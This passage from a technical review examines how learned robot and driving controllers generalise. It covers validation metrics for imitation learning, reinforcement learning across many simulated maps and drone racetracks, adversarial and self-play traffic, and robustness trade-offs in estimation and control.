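This comparison is partly unfair. Cowling measured each policy's error over the actions it carries out before observing again, which is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. Errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, which raises ACT's error relative to Diffusion Policy's. SmolVLA and π₀.₅ both use 50 steps and can be compared directly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%.

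Failure to start caused nearly all of that difference and was also the most common failure in the study. It can even improve a policy's validation results, because the recordings include time before the demonstrator moves, and a policy that keeps still matches them there. When Cowling trimmed these idle beginnings from the training recordings, matched Diffusion Policy networks succeeded in 34 of 70 runs, up from 2 of 40. Their validation results were slightly worse, but the held-out recordings were also trimmed, so the two sets of validation results are not strictly comparable.

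Part of the failure came from distribution shift, because the room was darker during the tests than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy networks trained on the full recordings started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

### When the loss rises and the actions improve

Cowling also measured the loss and the action error on the held-out demonstrations at ten points during training. For SmolVLA and both versions of Diffusion Policy, the loss was lowest at the first point, whatever the number of demonstrations. By the end, it had risen to two to five times that value. Over the same period, the action error stayed roughly level for small datasets and fell by up to 29% for large ones. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training after a tenth of the planned steps, before this fall in action error.

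These curves fit the calculation with a₁ and a₂, in which memorising raises the loss but not the action error. ACT is a useful comparison because its loss is itself an error in the actions. Its loss and action error both fell a little and then stayed flat.

However, Cowling ran only the final networks on the robot, so the study shows that actions can move closer to held-out demonstrations as the loss rises, but not that the robot succeeds more often. The evidence for higher success comes from OCBench and from Allshire and colleagues. Cowling's results also come from one arm and one task in one laboratory.

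In the two real-robot studies, Allshire and colleagues found that policies with a lower training loss succeeded more often, while Cowling found the opposite for ACT, SmolVLA and π₀.₅. The results probably differ because of the data. Allshire and colleagues compared policies trained on the same demonstrations, so a lower loss meant a closer fit to the same material. Cowling compared networks trained on different amounts of data. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail at the task because its training data may cover too few situations.

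### Held-out measures that do predict success

In some conditions, validation loss is a good guide. Foster and colleagues proved that if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then

expert's expected reward − policy's expected reward ≤ 4R × D²

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution of runs and the policy's. D² is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, where P and Q are the probabilities of a given run under the expert and the policy. It ranges from 0, if the two produce the same runs equally often, to 2, if they have no runs in common.

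The logarithmic loss is closely tied to this distance. Suppose the expert always produces the same run, and the policy reproduces it with probability p. Then D² = 2 − 2√p, and the logarithmic loss, added up over the run, is −ln p. D² never exceeds −ln p, so a small loss on held-out runs guarantees a reward close to the expert's. For p = 0.99, both are about 0.01, and the policy's reward is below the expert's by at most 4% of R.

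This measure would also reveal a policy that does not start moving. In the earlier red-light example, a policy that stays stopped is wrong on only one of 300 images. But if it gives the first movement a probability of 0.001, that one image adds 6.9 to the logarithmic loss, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Foster and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated walking figure, using 500 expert demonstrations of 500 steps each. When they trained with the logarithmic loss, validation loss correlated closely with reward over one training run. With squared error, the correlation was weaker, and some saved policies had about the same validation loss but different rewards.

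Their conditions were much simpler than those of a robot arm that learns from people. The expert was a small neural network that acted on the current state alone, and the policy had the same design. Human demonstrators vary and follow plans that a single observation does not show. The flow-matching loss is also not a logarithmic loss.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve action error for these robot arms by counting only errors in the parts of a demonstration that decide whether the task succeeds. In simulation and on real robots, this measure tracked success better than ordinary squared error. It can still give a misleading score to a policy that solves the task in a way no demonstrator used, and it is less suitable for long tasks that need planning or memory.

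A simulator avoids this problem because, unlike in a recording, the policy's own actions, including its mistakes, decide what happens next. Allshire and colleagues rebuilt their robot and its three test tasks in simulation, then tested 12 saved networks both there and on the real robot. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.91 for average progress on the tasks and 0.85 for the rate of complete success, though 12 networks and three tasks are a small sample.

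## Reinforcement learning on few or many roads and racetracks

A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator needs no recorded drives, but engineers still have to choose the roads, racetracks and traffic it trains on. If they choose too few, the policy can learn a sequence of movements that works only in those settings.

### One traffic pattern at a time

*Reactive Collision Avoidance using Evolutionary Neural Networks* (Eraqi, Emad Eldin and Moustafa, 2016) trained small steering networks by artificial evolution. Each network steered a simulated car that drove at constant speed among other vehicles and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it at several angles. Training began with 200 networks with random weights. A network's fitness was the number of time steps it drove before its first collision. The program chose the fitter networks as parents, mixed and randomly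 altered their weights to produce the next 200, and repeated the process.

At first the car survived by turning on the spot, away from the other cars. The researchers stopped this by giving any network that did it a fitness of zero. They then trained one network on each of four traffic patterns and tested each network on all four.

| Trained on | Steps survived, pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
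|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 2,115 | 544 | 558 | 432 |
| Pattern 2 | 595 | 2,305 | 136 | 931 |
| Pattern 3 | 159 | 351 | 3,050 | 460 |
| Pattern 4 | 559 | 334 | 1,080 | 2,560 |

On average, the networks survived about 2,500 steps in the traffic they had trained on and about 500 in the other patterns.

Next, Eraqi and colleagues trained a network on one pattern until it did well enough, then added a second pattern to its fitness score, and later a third. The final network survived 1,970, 2,123 and 1,467 steps on the three patterns, so it could learn added patterns without forgetting earlier ones. They give no result for this network on the fourth pattern, so the experiment does not show whether it could handle traffic it had not trained on.

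### One map or many

Four patterns are too few to show how performance depends on the number of training scenarios. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, presented a driving simulator that can generate any number of maps. It builds each one from blocks such as straights, bends, slip roads, roundabouts and junctions:

1. Choose a type of block at random, along with details such as its curvature and number of lanes.
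2. Rotate the block so that it connects to an open end of the existing road.
3. If it overlaps the existing road, discard it and try another. After too many failures, remove the previous block as well.
4. Continue until the map has the required number of blocks.

The policy observes 240 distances to nearby obstacles, the car's own motion and the positions of checkpoints along the route. It receives a reward for progress and speed, a bonus for reaching the destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The other cars follow simple rules and react to the car the policy drives.

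Li and colleagues trained policies on different numbers of maps with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested them on maps held out of training. Policies trained on a single map succeeded far more often on that map than on new ones. Adding training maps kept raising success on new maps and sharply reduced crashes and departures from the road. With enough maps, test success matched training success. This shows that training on few maps causes a large generalisation gap, but not that the overfitting was harmful.

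More training scenarios also helped on real roads, which Li and colleagues imported from Waymo's recordings. With more than 100 training scenarios, the policies did slightly better in the test than in training, probably because the test was easier. People had carefully selected the 100 test scenarios, while the training set included noisy and invalid recordings. The better test results are therefore weak evidence of how well the policies generalise.

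Training on more generated maps greatly improved the policies' success on new generated maps but did not change their success in the Waymo scenarios, which use real roads. When Li and colleagues kept the training set at 100 scenarios but replaced the generated maps with real ones, success on real roads rose.

Engineers who have only one training environment can sometimes create variety from it. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Robot Navigation Generalization through Scenario Augmentation*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a wheeled robot in a single simulated room of 8 by 8 metres. In some runs, the software multiplied all the distances and forward speeds the policy observed by a random factor, then divided the forward speed it commanded by the same factor. With a factor of 2, a wall 1 metre away appears to be 2 metres away, and a command to drive at 0.6 metres per second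 moves the robot at 0.3. The policy trains in what appear to be rooms of many sizes, though all have the same layout. Wang and colleagues report much better navigation in unseen environments. After comparing other possible causes of poor behaviour there, such as the reward, they conclude that the main one was too few training scenarios.

### Test scenes inside the training set

A test on new maps is useful only if the maps really are new. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, discovered that a default setting in MetaDrive can put test scenes inside the training set without warning. They tested their policies with the random seeds 10,000 to 10,019, which they had not used in training. According to their description, MetaDrive chooses a scene by the rule

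scene number = seed mod number of scenes

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The default number of scenes is 100, so the test seeds selected scenes 0 to 19, all of which were in the training set.

Tetteh and Fleming compared two ways to limit collisions. The baseline raises the penalty for collisions only after the policy has exceeded an allowed total. Their method also uses a pretrained image-and-language model to recognise danger before a collision. They counted a run as a catastrophe if its collision cost exceeded four times the allowed total. With the default number of scenes, both methods had catastrophes in about 40% of runs, which suggested that the danger signal was useless. The table below gives the results with 10,000 scenes.

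| MetaDrive traffic | Catastrophes, baseline | Catastrophes, with danger signal |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% |

Only the difference in medium traffic is statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 26 percentage points.

The leak may not fully explain the change. Tetteh and Fleming say that all their MetaDrive runs use the new setting. If that includes the training runs, the policies also trained on a much more varied set of scenes, which could itself have made the danger signal more useful.

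The correction may also be incomplete. Dividing 10,000 by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0, so by the rule as printed, the test seeds still select scenes 0 to 19. Unless the code works differently, those scenes can still appear in training, though each comes up a hundredth as often as before. A safer method is to reserve separate ranges of scene numbers for training and testing, and to check which scenes the simulator actually loads.

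This error cannot explain the gap that Li and colleagues found with a single training map. If the number of scenes had been 1 in their test, every seed would have selected the training map, and there would have been no gap.

### Drones that memorise a racetrack

The task in drone racing is always to fly through the gates in order as fast as possible, but a policy trained on one track can fail completely on another, as Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*. Their policy receives the drone's orientation and motion, its own previous action and the positions of the next two gates. It sets the total thrust and how fast the drone rotates about each axis.

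Specialist policies, each trained on a single track, completed 0.0% of runs on unseen tracks. Two experiments show why. In the first, a specialist for a track called Figure8 flew that track with an extra gate placed on its usual path. The drone did not need to change its path, but after passing through the new gate it became unstable and crashed. The extra gate changed the positions that the policy observed, and the policy had never trained on that combination of gates and motion. In the second, a specialist for a track called BigS flew a track called Kidney. It turned right at the first gate, as BigS required, and crashed because Kidney went the other way.

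These policies had found one fast path by trial and error, without being given one to follow, and learned the actions that went with it. Training on several tracks one after another did not help. When Green and colleagues trained a policy this way on four tracks, its success on each earlier track fell to zero as soon as training on the next one began. Eraqi and colleagues had avoided this by keeping the old traffic patterns in the fitness score.

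### Training one policy for many tracks

Green and colleagues trained a generalist policy by running 96 simulations at once and updating the policy with the results from all of them. A program generates each track by picking random points in space, drawing a smooth closed curve based on them, and placing gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing along it. Every track therefore has at least one smooth path through all its gates. The program rejects tracks whose gates are too close together or too near the edge.

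When the policy stops improving on a track, the program is likely to replace it with a new one. It calculates the rank correlation ρ between time and reward over the last 600 training rounds on that track. If the reward rose steadily throughout, ρ would be 1, and if it had no trend, ρ would be about 0. The chance of replacing the track in the next round is

p = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

This is 0.4% for ρ = 0.5, about 9% for ρ = 0.1 and 100% for ρ = 0. The program needs no target reward, which would be hard to set because a good reward differs from track to track. It made about 3,000 replacements, so the policy trained on roughly 3,100 tracks in all.

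Green and colleagues compared the generalist with the specialists and with Environment as Policy (EaP) on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 attempts on each. EaP is an earlier method that changes the layout of the training tracks as the policy improves.

| Policy | Success on unseen tracks | Performance-weighted success score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 69.8% | 0.1652 |
| Generalist using a camera | 60.8% | 0.0522 |
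| EaP | 2.4% | 0.0222 |
| Specialist | 0.0% | 0.0003 |

The camera version observes the gates only in an image, but it still receives the drone's orientation and motion as numbers.

The performance-weighted success score combines success and speed. A track counts as a success if the drone completes at least one lap without crashing. The score is

average over test tracks of (success ÷ fastest lap time in seconds)

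where success is 1 or 0. Suppose one policy completes seven of ten tracks with laps of 5 seconds, and another completes all ten with laps of 8 seconds. The first scores 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the second scores 1/8 = 0.125. The score therefore ranks the policy that crashes on three tracks above the one that never crashes. That may suit a race, but Green and colleagues themselves note that one crash often destroys the drone. The score also depends on how long the tracks are, so it can only compare policies tested on the same ones.

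EaP's success rate and score are inconsistent if success means the same thing in both. With a success rate of 2.4%, a score of 0.0222 would require laps of about 1.1 seconds, but EaP took 4.7 to 7.5 seconds on the tracks for which the paper lists its times. The paper may average the score over successful attempts only, so that a track completed once in 25 attempts counts in full. Either way, the generalist is far ahead, with 29 times EaP's success rate and 7.4 times its score.

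The size of this lead also depends on the choice of test tracks. The program that made the training tracks also made 31 of the 40 test tracks, and people designed the other nine, so the test mainly measures performance on new tracks of a familiar kind. EaP was trained on tracks from a different source, which made the test harder for it. Green and colleagues have not yet tested moving gates, new kinds of obstacle or very different tracks.

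### What made the generalist better

Green and colleagues also changed parts of the training one at a time. Some of the scores below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1652 |
| Gates placed uniformly at random | 0.0807 |
| Network with memory of past observations | 0.1431 |
| No weight decay, tracks replaced when learning flattens | 0.111 |
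| No weight decay, same 96 tracks throughout | 0.1004 |
| No weight decay, tracks replaced at random times | 0.097 |

Training on smooth tracks doubled the score compared with training on randomly placed gates. Random placement can produce tracks that no drone could fly or that teach the policy little. However, part of the advantage may be due to the test tracks, most of which were also smooth curves.

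Weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, seems to have mattered more than replacing tracks. If it is the only difference between the first and fourth rows, it raised the score by about 49%. A strength of 0.00001 worked best, and ten times that did harm. Replacing tracks when learning flattened raised the score by only 10%, even though it increased the number of training tracks from 96 to about 3,100. Replacing them at random times lowered the score by 3%. Adding tracks beyond the first 96 therefore helped modestly, and only when the policy had time to learn each one.

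### Does generality cost speed?

Green and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against a strict trade-off between performance and generalisation. These results include lap times on four human-designed tracks. Each specialist had trained on the track it was timed on, while the generalist had trained on none of the four.

| Track | Specialist, simulated | Generalist, simulated | EaP, simulated | Generalist, real drone |
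|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 4.75 s | 3.27 s |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 7.51 s | 4.63 s |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 4.94 s | 3.51 s |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | crash | 5.28 s |

The generalist was faster and far more reliable than EaP. Generalising therefore did not require flying as slowly as EaP did, and better training improved both speed and generalisation. The real drone also completed every lap on all four tracks, although it relied on motion capture to track its position.

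The generalist was still slower than the specialists. Green and colleagues report an average speed loss of 14.52%. The generalist's laps took 18% longer on average, ranging from 9% longer on SplitS to 37% longer on Kidney.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable with the policy's current observations. On a single track, the next two gates and the drone's motion usually reveal the drone's position, so a specialist can prepare for gates further ahead. A generalist may face two tracks that share the next two gates but differ at the third, and it has to choose one action that suits both. It might lose less speed if it could observe more gates ahead.

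General training can also help to produce a specialist. When Green and colleagues continued training the generalist on a single track, it needed 23% as many training rounds as a new specialist and reached equal or better lap times. They do not report whether it could still fly other tracks, and the experiment with four successive tracks suggests that it might not. Since policies trained this way can beat the original specialists, the speed given up for generality may be somewhat more than 14.52%.

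On this evidence, training a policy on many well-chosen tracks can make it much more reliable but moderately slower. Such a policy is also a good starting point for training a specialist, which is still faster in a race on a known track.

### From overtaking to avoiding collisions

The drones trained on many tracks of the same kind. A skill learned in one setting may also be useful in another. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a car to overtake on a simulated racetrack with 15 other cars, then tested it at a junction it had never trained on.

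The policy observes 170 distances across a 90-degree view and controls the throttle and steering. Its reward grows with the square of the throttle setting. A collision has no explicit penalty, but it ends the run, so the policy loses the reward it could still have earned. One version trained by driving in the same direction as the other cars, and a second by driving against fast oncoming traffic.

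The researchers ran both policies on a one-tenth-scale car without further training. Another small car approached from the right, the left or head-on at a model junction, with ten trials for each. They compared the policies with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a simplified model of the car.

| Controller | Avoided, from the right | Avoided, head-on | Avoided, from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
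| Conventional planner | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Trained with the traffic | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Trained against the traffic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

In the side-on tests, both policies avoided 70 to 80% of collisions, but they beat the planner by only one trial in each direction, which is no evidence of a real difference. In the head-on tests, the second version, the only one that had practised with oncoming cars, avoided six collisions and the first version avoided three. These results fit the idea that a policy needs training situations like those it will meet, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The tests also took place at 1 metre per second, so they provide little evidence about emergency manoeuvres at road speeds.

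### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Ordinary traffic contains few near-collisions, so a policy trained on it gets little practice avoiding them. Adversarial training adds another vehicle, and a program plans its path to cause a near-collision. If these paths are too extreme, the policy may learn to handle manoeuvres no real driver would make, or become too cautious in normal traffic.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, developed a generator called SAGE that lets engineers adjust how aggressive the attacks are. They start with a network that predicts realistic vehicle paths and train two versions of it. One favours collisions and the other favours realism, and both learn to prefer paths that stay on the road. SAGE then mixes the weights of the two networks:

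mixed weights = (1 − λ) × realistic weights + λ × aggressive weights

Setting λ closer to 1 makes the attacks more aggressive without further training of the generator. While the driving policy trains, the program gradually increases both λ and the share of runs that contain an attack.

Nie and colleagues trained driving policies in MetaDrive on real scenarios from Waymo. They compared SAGE with an earlier generator, CAT, with rule-based attacks, and with recorded traffic alone. They tested every policy against all three kinds of attack.

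| Training traffic | Collisions, SAGE attacks | Collisions, CAT attacks | Collisions, rule-based attacks | Route completion, SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% | 69% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% | 58% |
| Rule-based | 33% | 35% | 29% | 50% |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% | 62% |

Each adversarially trained policy had its lowest or joint-lowest collision rate against the generator it was trained with. Each had partly fitted the behaviour of one attacker, as the evolved networks of 2016 had fitted one pattern of traffic. A test that uses only the training generator would therefore overstate how safe a policy is. Still, all three kinds of adversarial training reduced collisions against every kind of attack, compared with training on recorded traffic alone.

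The policy trained on rule-based attacks drove about a third more slowly than the one trained with SAGE, and it completed less of its route than the policy that had never trained against attacks. The SAGE policy had few collisions without this loss of progress. Nie and colleagues report that it also had the best overall performance in ordinary driving, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. They attribute this to the gradual increase in difficulty, which keeps normal traffic in the training. Adversarial training therefore does not have to make ordinary driving worse, but poorly chosen attacks can reduce a policy's progress.

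### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other cars. As the policy gets better at driving, so do its copies, and they keep creating new situations for each other. Engineers need neither human demonstrations nor a separate program to control the traffic.

The main precedent is Gigaflow (2025), which trained one policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists in many simulations at once. *SHRED* (2026) adds variety by giving each type of road user its own way of moving, rewards and destinations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that such training takes billions of steps. Fast simulators make this practical. Training in *TerraTransfer* (2026) processed about 3 million steps a second on 16 graphics processors, or a billion in less than six minutes.

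*TerraTransfer* takes only the road layouts from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real drives, and uses a program to place the cars and set their destinations. Its simulator, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes, can load anything from five hand-built towns to nearly half a million Waymo scenarios.

Several self-play policies have driven on new roads without further training. The policy in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained for 3 billion steps on 22 stretches of American motorway, each about 500 metres long. On 512 scenarios that started from recordings of real motorway traffic, it did better than an earlier self-play method on every measure. *Pictura* (2026) trained a policy from camera images for 50 billion steps in CARLA's towns and tested it on road layouts from Waymo. Copies of the policy also drove the other cars in that test, so it didn't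 measure how well the policy handles human drivers.

Training on more roads cannot solve the separate problem of driving among humans. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street and each can swerve to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if both go left or both go right, and collide otherwise. Self-play can settle on either rule, since both give a training cost of zero. If it settles on left and human drivers go right, the policy collides with every human it meets this way, however many streets it trained on. As with the linear controllers trained from too few starting states, several solutions are perfect in training, and the training scenarios do not determine which will work elsewhere.

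*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) found a related failure in policies trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies handled junctions without collisions in purpose-built scenarios and almost always turned from the correct lane. On two outside benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax, they did worse than Gigaflow. They relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which is reasonable when every other driver is a copy of the same policy. They also ignored stop signs and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights. These last two faults come from the training rules, so adding a second city would not necessarily have removed them.

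One remedy is to bring some human behaviour back into training. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behaviour. In the narrow street, this would favour the side that people choose. According to *SPACeR*, the resulting policies are competitive with the best imitation-learning methods and keep the scalability of self-play.

Self-play has not always outperformed simpler training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among recorded and rule-following cars with versions in which copies of the policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. The policies performed similarly on average over six closed-loop tests, and self-play had no consistent advantage, even though its versions received twice as many training updates. The comparison used far fewer policy-driven cars than the largest self-play systems, and the traffic without self-play was already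 varied, so self-play may have had little to add.

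## The price of robustness and safety: camera-based control and quadcopter navigation

The drone policy that could fly many tracks was slower on each one than a policy specialised for that track, but lap times alone do not show how much of that loss was unavoidable. In simpler systems, researchers can derive mathematically how much performance a controller must give up to be robust.

### A camera that gets noisier

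A car can steer by camera using a neural network that estimates its position from each image and a conventional controller that steers using that estimate. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) assumes that the network works well but that the engineers have misjudged how noisy its estimates are. This could happen if all the training images show clear weather and the car then drives in rain.

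They study a linear system in which

next state = A × state + disturbance

measurement = C × state + camera noise

An estimator combines each measurement with a prediction from the previous estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain K sets how strongly the estimate follows the camera. Al Makdah and colleagues judge each gain by its error and its sensitivity. The error is the long-run average squared difference between the estimate and the true state, calculated for the noise level found in training. The sensitivity is how fast this error grows with the noise variance. The estimator with the smallest error is called the Kalman filter. An estimator with K = 0 ignores the camera, so its sensitivity is zero.

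For a one-dimensional example, let the state be a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, in centimetres. At each step, the car drifts by a random amount with variance 9, and the camera measures the offset with noise of variance r. The controller always tries to return the car to the centre, so the predicted offset is zero and the estimate is K times the camera's reading. The car therefore moves back by K times the measured offset:

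next offset = (1 − K) × offset − K × noise + drift

For any K between 0 and 2, this settles to

average squared offset = (9 + K²r) / (K(2 − K))

Each extra unit of noise variance adds K/(2 − K), the sensitivity. Suppose the engineers measured a noise variance of 4 in clear weather, and rain triples the standard deviation of the noise, raising the variance to 36.

| Gain K | Sensitivity | Average squared offset, clear | Average squared offset, rain |
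|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 31.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 13.3 | 24.0 |
| 0.39 | 0.24 | 15.3 | 23.1 |

A gain of 0.75 is best in clear weather, but in rain it lets too much noise into the steering, and 0.5 works better. The two gains perform equally well at a noise variance of 9. An engineer who expected rain would choose 0.39. The trade-off arises because the engineer fixes the gain before knowing the weather. A car that could measure its camera's noise and adjust the gain would match the best entry in each column.

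For the general case, Al Makdah and colleagues limit the error and find the gain K with the lowest sensitivity within that limit. They prove that this lowest sensitivity falls steadily as the limit rises, until K reaches zero. At each solution, the gradients of error and sensitivity point in opposite directions, so no small change in K can reduce both.

The same argument shows that a little robustness can be gained with almost no loss of accuracy. The Kalman filter minimises the error, so lowering K slightly hardly affects the error but still reduces the sensitivity. In the car example, lowering the gain from 0.75 to 0.70 raises the average squared offset in clear weather by 0.4% and cuts the sensitivity by 10%. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theorem, which shows that the most accurate estimator is not the most robust one. Low sensitivity is useful only if the car also stays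 in its lane. As K approaches zero, the sensitivity disappears, but the car drifts further and further away.

Al Makdah and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that followed a path using position measurements from a camera. They designed its controllers for a noise variance of 0.1 and then raised the variance to 2.5. The Kalman filter tracked the path better at the expected noise level and after small increases, while a more robust filter did better after large ones. Position errors from the driving simulator CARLA do not follow a bell curve, but the trade-off appeared with them too, as the most accurate of six estimators was again the most sensitive.

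### How severe the trade-off is

This proof shows that a trade-off exists, but not how large it is, as Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, point out. They study an adversary who sees the measurements and can change them by a total of at most ε. Suppose the estimate is L times a single measurement and already has an error of size e. The worst change pushes the estimate further from the truth by |L|ε, so

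increase in squared error = 2ε|L|e + ε²L²

The damage therefore grows with L, and L must be large when the state barely affects the measurement. If a sensor's reading changes by 0.1 when the car moves 1 cm, the estimator must multiply the reading by about 10 to recover the position. A change of 0.1 in the reading then shifts the estimate by 1 cm. Zhang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form for systems with many dimensions, and conclude that the trade-off is worse when the state is hard to observe. Engineers can therefore ease this trade-off by adding or moving a sensor as well as by changing the estimator.

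### Staying near the training images

Al Makdah and colleagues treat the camera's noise as independent of the car's position. But the errors of a learned position estimate often depend on position, because the network was trained on few images from unusual positions. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) uses this dependence to prove that a car stays close to its training data.

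Let d be the largest distance between the car's state and the nearest training example, and d₀ what this distance would be without perception errors. Let e₀ be the largest perception error on the training examples, and m the most that the error can grow per metre away from them. Finally, let G be the most that the closed loop can amplify a perception error into a deviation of the car. Then

perception error ≤ e₀ + m × d

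d ≤ d₀ + G × perception error

Each inequality depends on the other, and substituting one into the other gives

d ≤ (d₀ + G × e₀) / (1 − m × G), if m × G is less than 1

Suppose e₀ is 0.1 metres, d₀ is 0.5 metres and m is 0.2. With G = 2, the car stays within 1.2 metres of its training data. With G = 4 the limit is 4.5 metres, and with G = 5 or more there is no limit. m must also hold over the whole distance. If the engineers have checked it only up to 2 metres from the training data, G can be at most 3.

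Dean and colleagues add this condition to the controller design, which must then balance low sensitivity to perception errors against following the path closely. They also show that some systems become unstable when a controller violates the condition, so it is more than a precaution.

A test of the method in the CARLA simulator used a network trained on about 30,000 dashboard images from around one route. Standard controllers, including one with a Kalman filter, drove the vehicle away from the training positions until the position estimates failed. The robust controllers kept it close to those positions. Robustness improved performance even on the familiar route, because the standard controllers were optimal only for a noise model that was wrong even there. Al Makdah and colleagues calculate the performance lost to robustness relative to an optimum that a learned camera system may never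 reach.

The guarantee requires known linear dynamics and densely sampled images. It accounts for how far the car is from its training positions, but not for changes in the weather.

### Worst-case pushes

A machine may also need to withstand disturbances such as gusts. The linear quadratic regulator minimises the average cost under random disturbances. An H∞-robust controller instead minimises the cost under the worst sequence of disturbances with a given total squared size.

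One example is a system whose next state is 0.5x + u + push, where x is the current state, u is the action, and each step adds a penalty of qx² + u². The number q describes the task because it sets how important it is to keep the state near zero. For both kinds of controller, the best action is u = −kx for some k.

Random pushes partly cancel each other, but when k is below 0.5, the worst pushes all go in the same direction. A steady push of size 1 holds the state at 1/(0.5 + k), so the cost per step is (q + k²)/(0.5 + k)², which is smallest at k = 2q. Once k exceeds 0.5, the controller overshoots, the worst pushes alternate in direction, and increasing k further raises the worst-case cost. The H∞-robust value of k is therefore 2q for q up to 0.25, and 0.5 for larger q.

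| Task (q) | k, average cost | k, worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Withstanding pushes requires a stronger reaction here, whereas withstanding camera noise required a weaker one. For the car in the lane, a steady push of 1 cm per step holds it 1.3 cm off-centre with a gain of 0.75 and 2 cm off-centre with a gain of 0.5. A claim that a controller is robust therefore means little until the engineer specifies the disturbance.

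The table also shows that the robust controller changes faster from task to task. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input, is 2, compared with about 0.67 for the ordinary controller.

### Why safe behaviour may be harder to copy

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this difference makes safe behaviour harder to learn from examples. Suppose a policy handles each new task by copying the controller for the nearest training task. Its error is then at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance to that task. If the constant triples, the training tasks must be a third as far apart to guarantee the same error. For target positions on a plane, that takes nine times as many tasks.

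Their theorem compares the two Lipschitz constants for systems with many dimensions:

constant with robustness ≥ c × constant without robustness

c = α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)]

As before, A and B describe the dynamics. R is the penalty on actions, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. α lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the strongest dynamics, the strongest effect of actions and the smallest penalty on actions all occur in the same direction.

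The theorem has three conditions:

- ‖A‖ must be well below 1, so the system must damp disturbances quickly without any control.
- A, B and the matrix through which disturbances enter must be symmetric and commute with one another and with R. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional problems like the one above.
- In at least one of the directions that determine α, neither A nor the effect of the disturbance may be zero.

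The factor c can be arbitrarily large if ‖A‖ is small enough, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem does not show that the robust controller changes faster. In the one-dimensional example, c is 0.33 and ‖A‖ is too large for the theorem to apply, yet the true ratio is 3. Slutzky and colleagues also found ratios above 1 in simulated systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore seems to understate the effect in such systems.

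To test the link with learning, they trained networks on 64,000 tasks to predict the best controller from the task, for systems with ten dimensions. The imitation error is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output, divided by the squared size of the correct output and multiplied by 10,000. On unseen tasks, the error was 1,266 for robust controllers and 14 for ordinary ones. On the training tasks, it was 1.2 for robust controllers and 13 for ordinary ones, so a poor fit to the training tasks cannot explain why the error on unseen tasks was larger for robust controllers.

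### Safe and unsafe teachers for a quadcopter

Slutzky and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated 27-gram quadcopter, which had two seconds to fly from its starting point to a target. They trained three neural networks as teachers. The first learned only to fly to the target. The second also received a large penalty for entering any of 25 banned cubes, each 0.8 metres wide and in the same place for every target. The third trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight.

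For each teacher, a smaller student network learned to predict the teacher's four rotor commands from the quadcopter's state and the target position. Each student trained on 3,000 examples from flights to 30 targets. The tests measured imitation error on new flights to these targets and on flights to ten other targets.

| Teacher | Imitation error, training targets | Imitation error, new targets | Typical difference in action, new targets |
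|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 | 5% |
| Avoids banned cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 | 12% |
| Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.2 | 14% |

All the students copied their teachers closely on training targets. On new targets, students with safe teachers made errors six to eight times as large as those of students whose teacher ignored safety.

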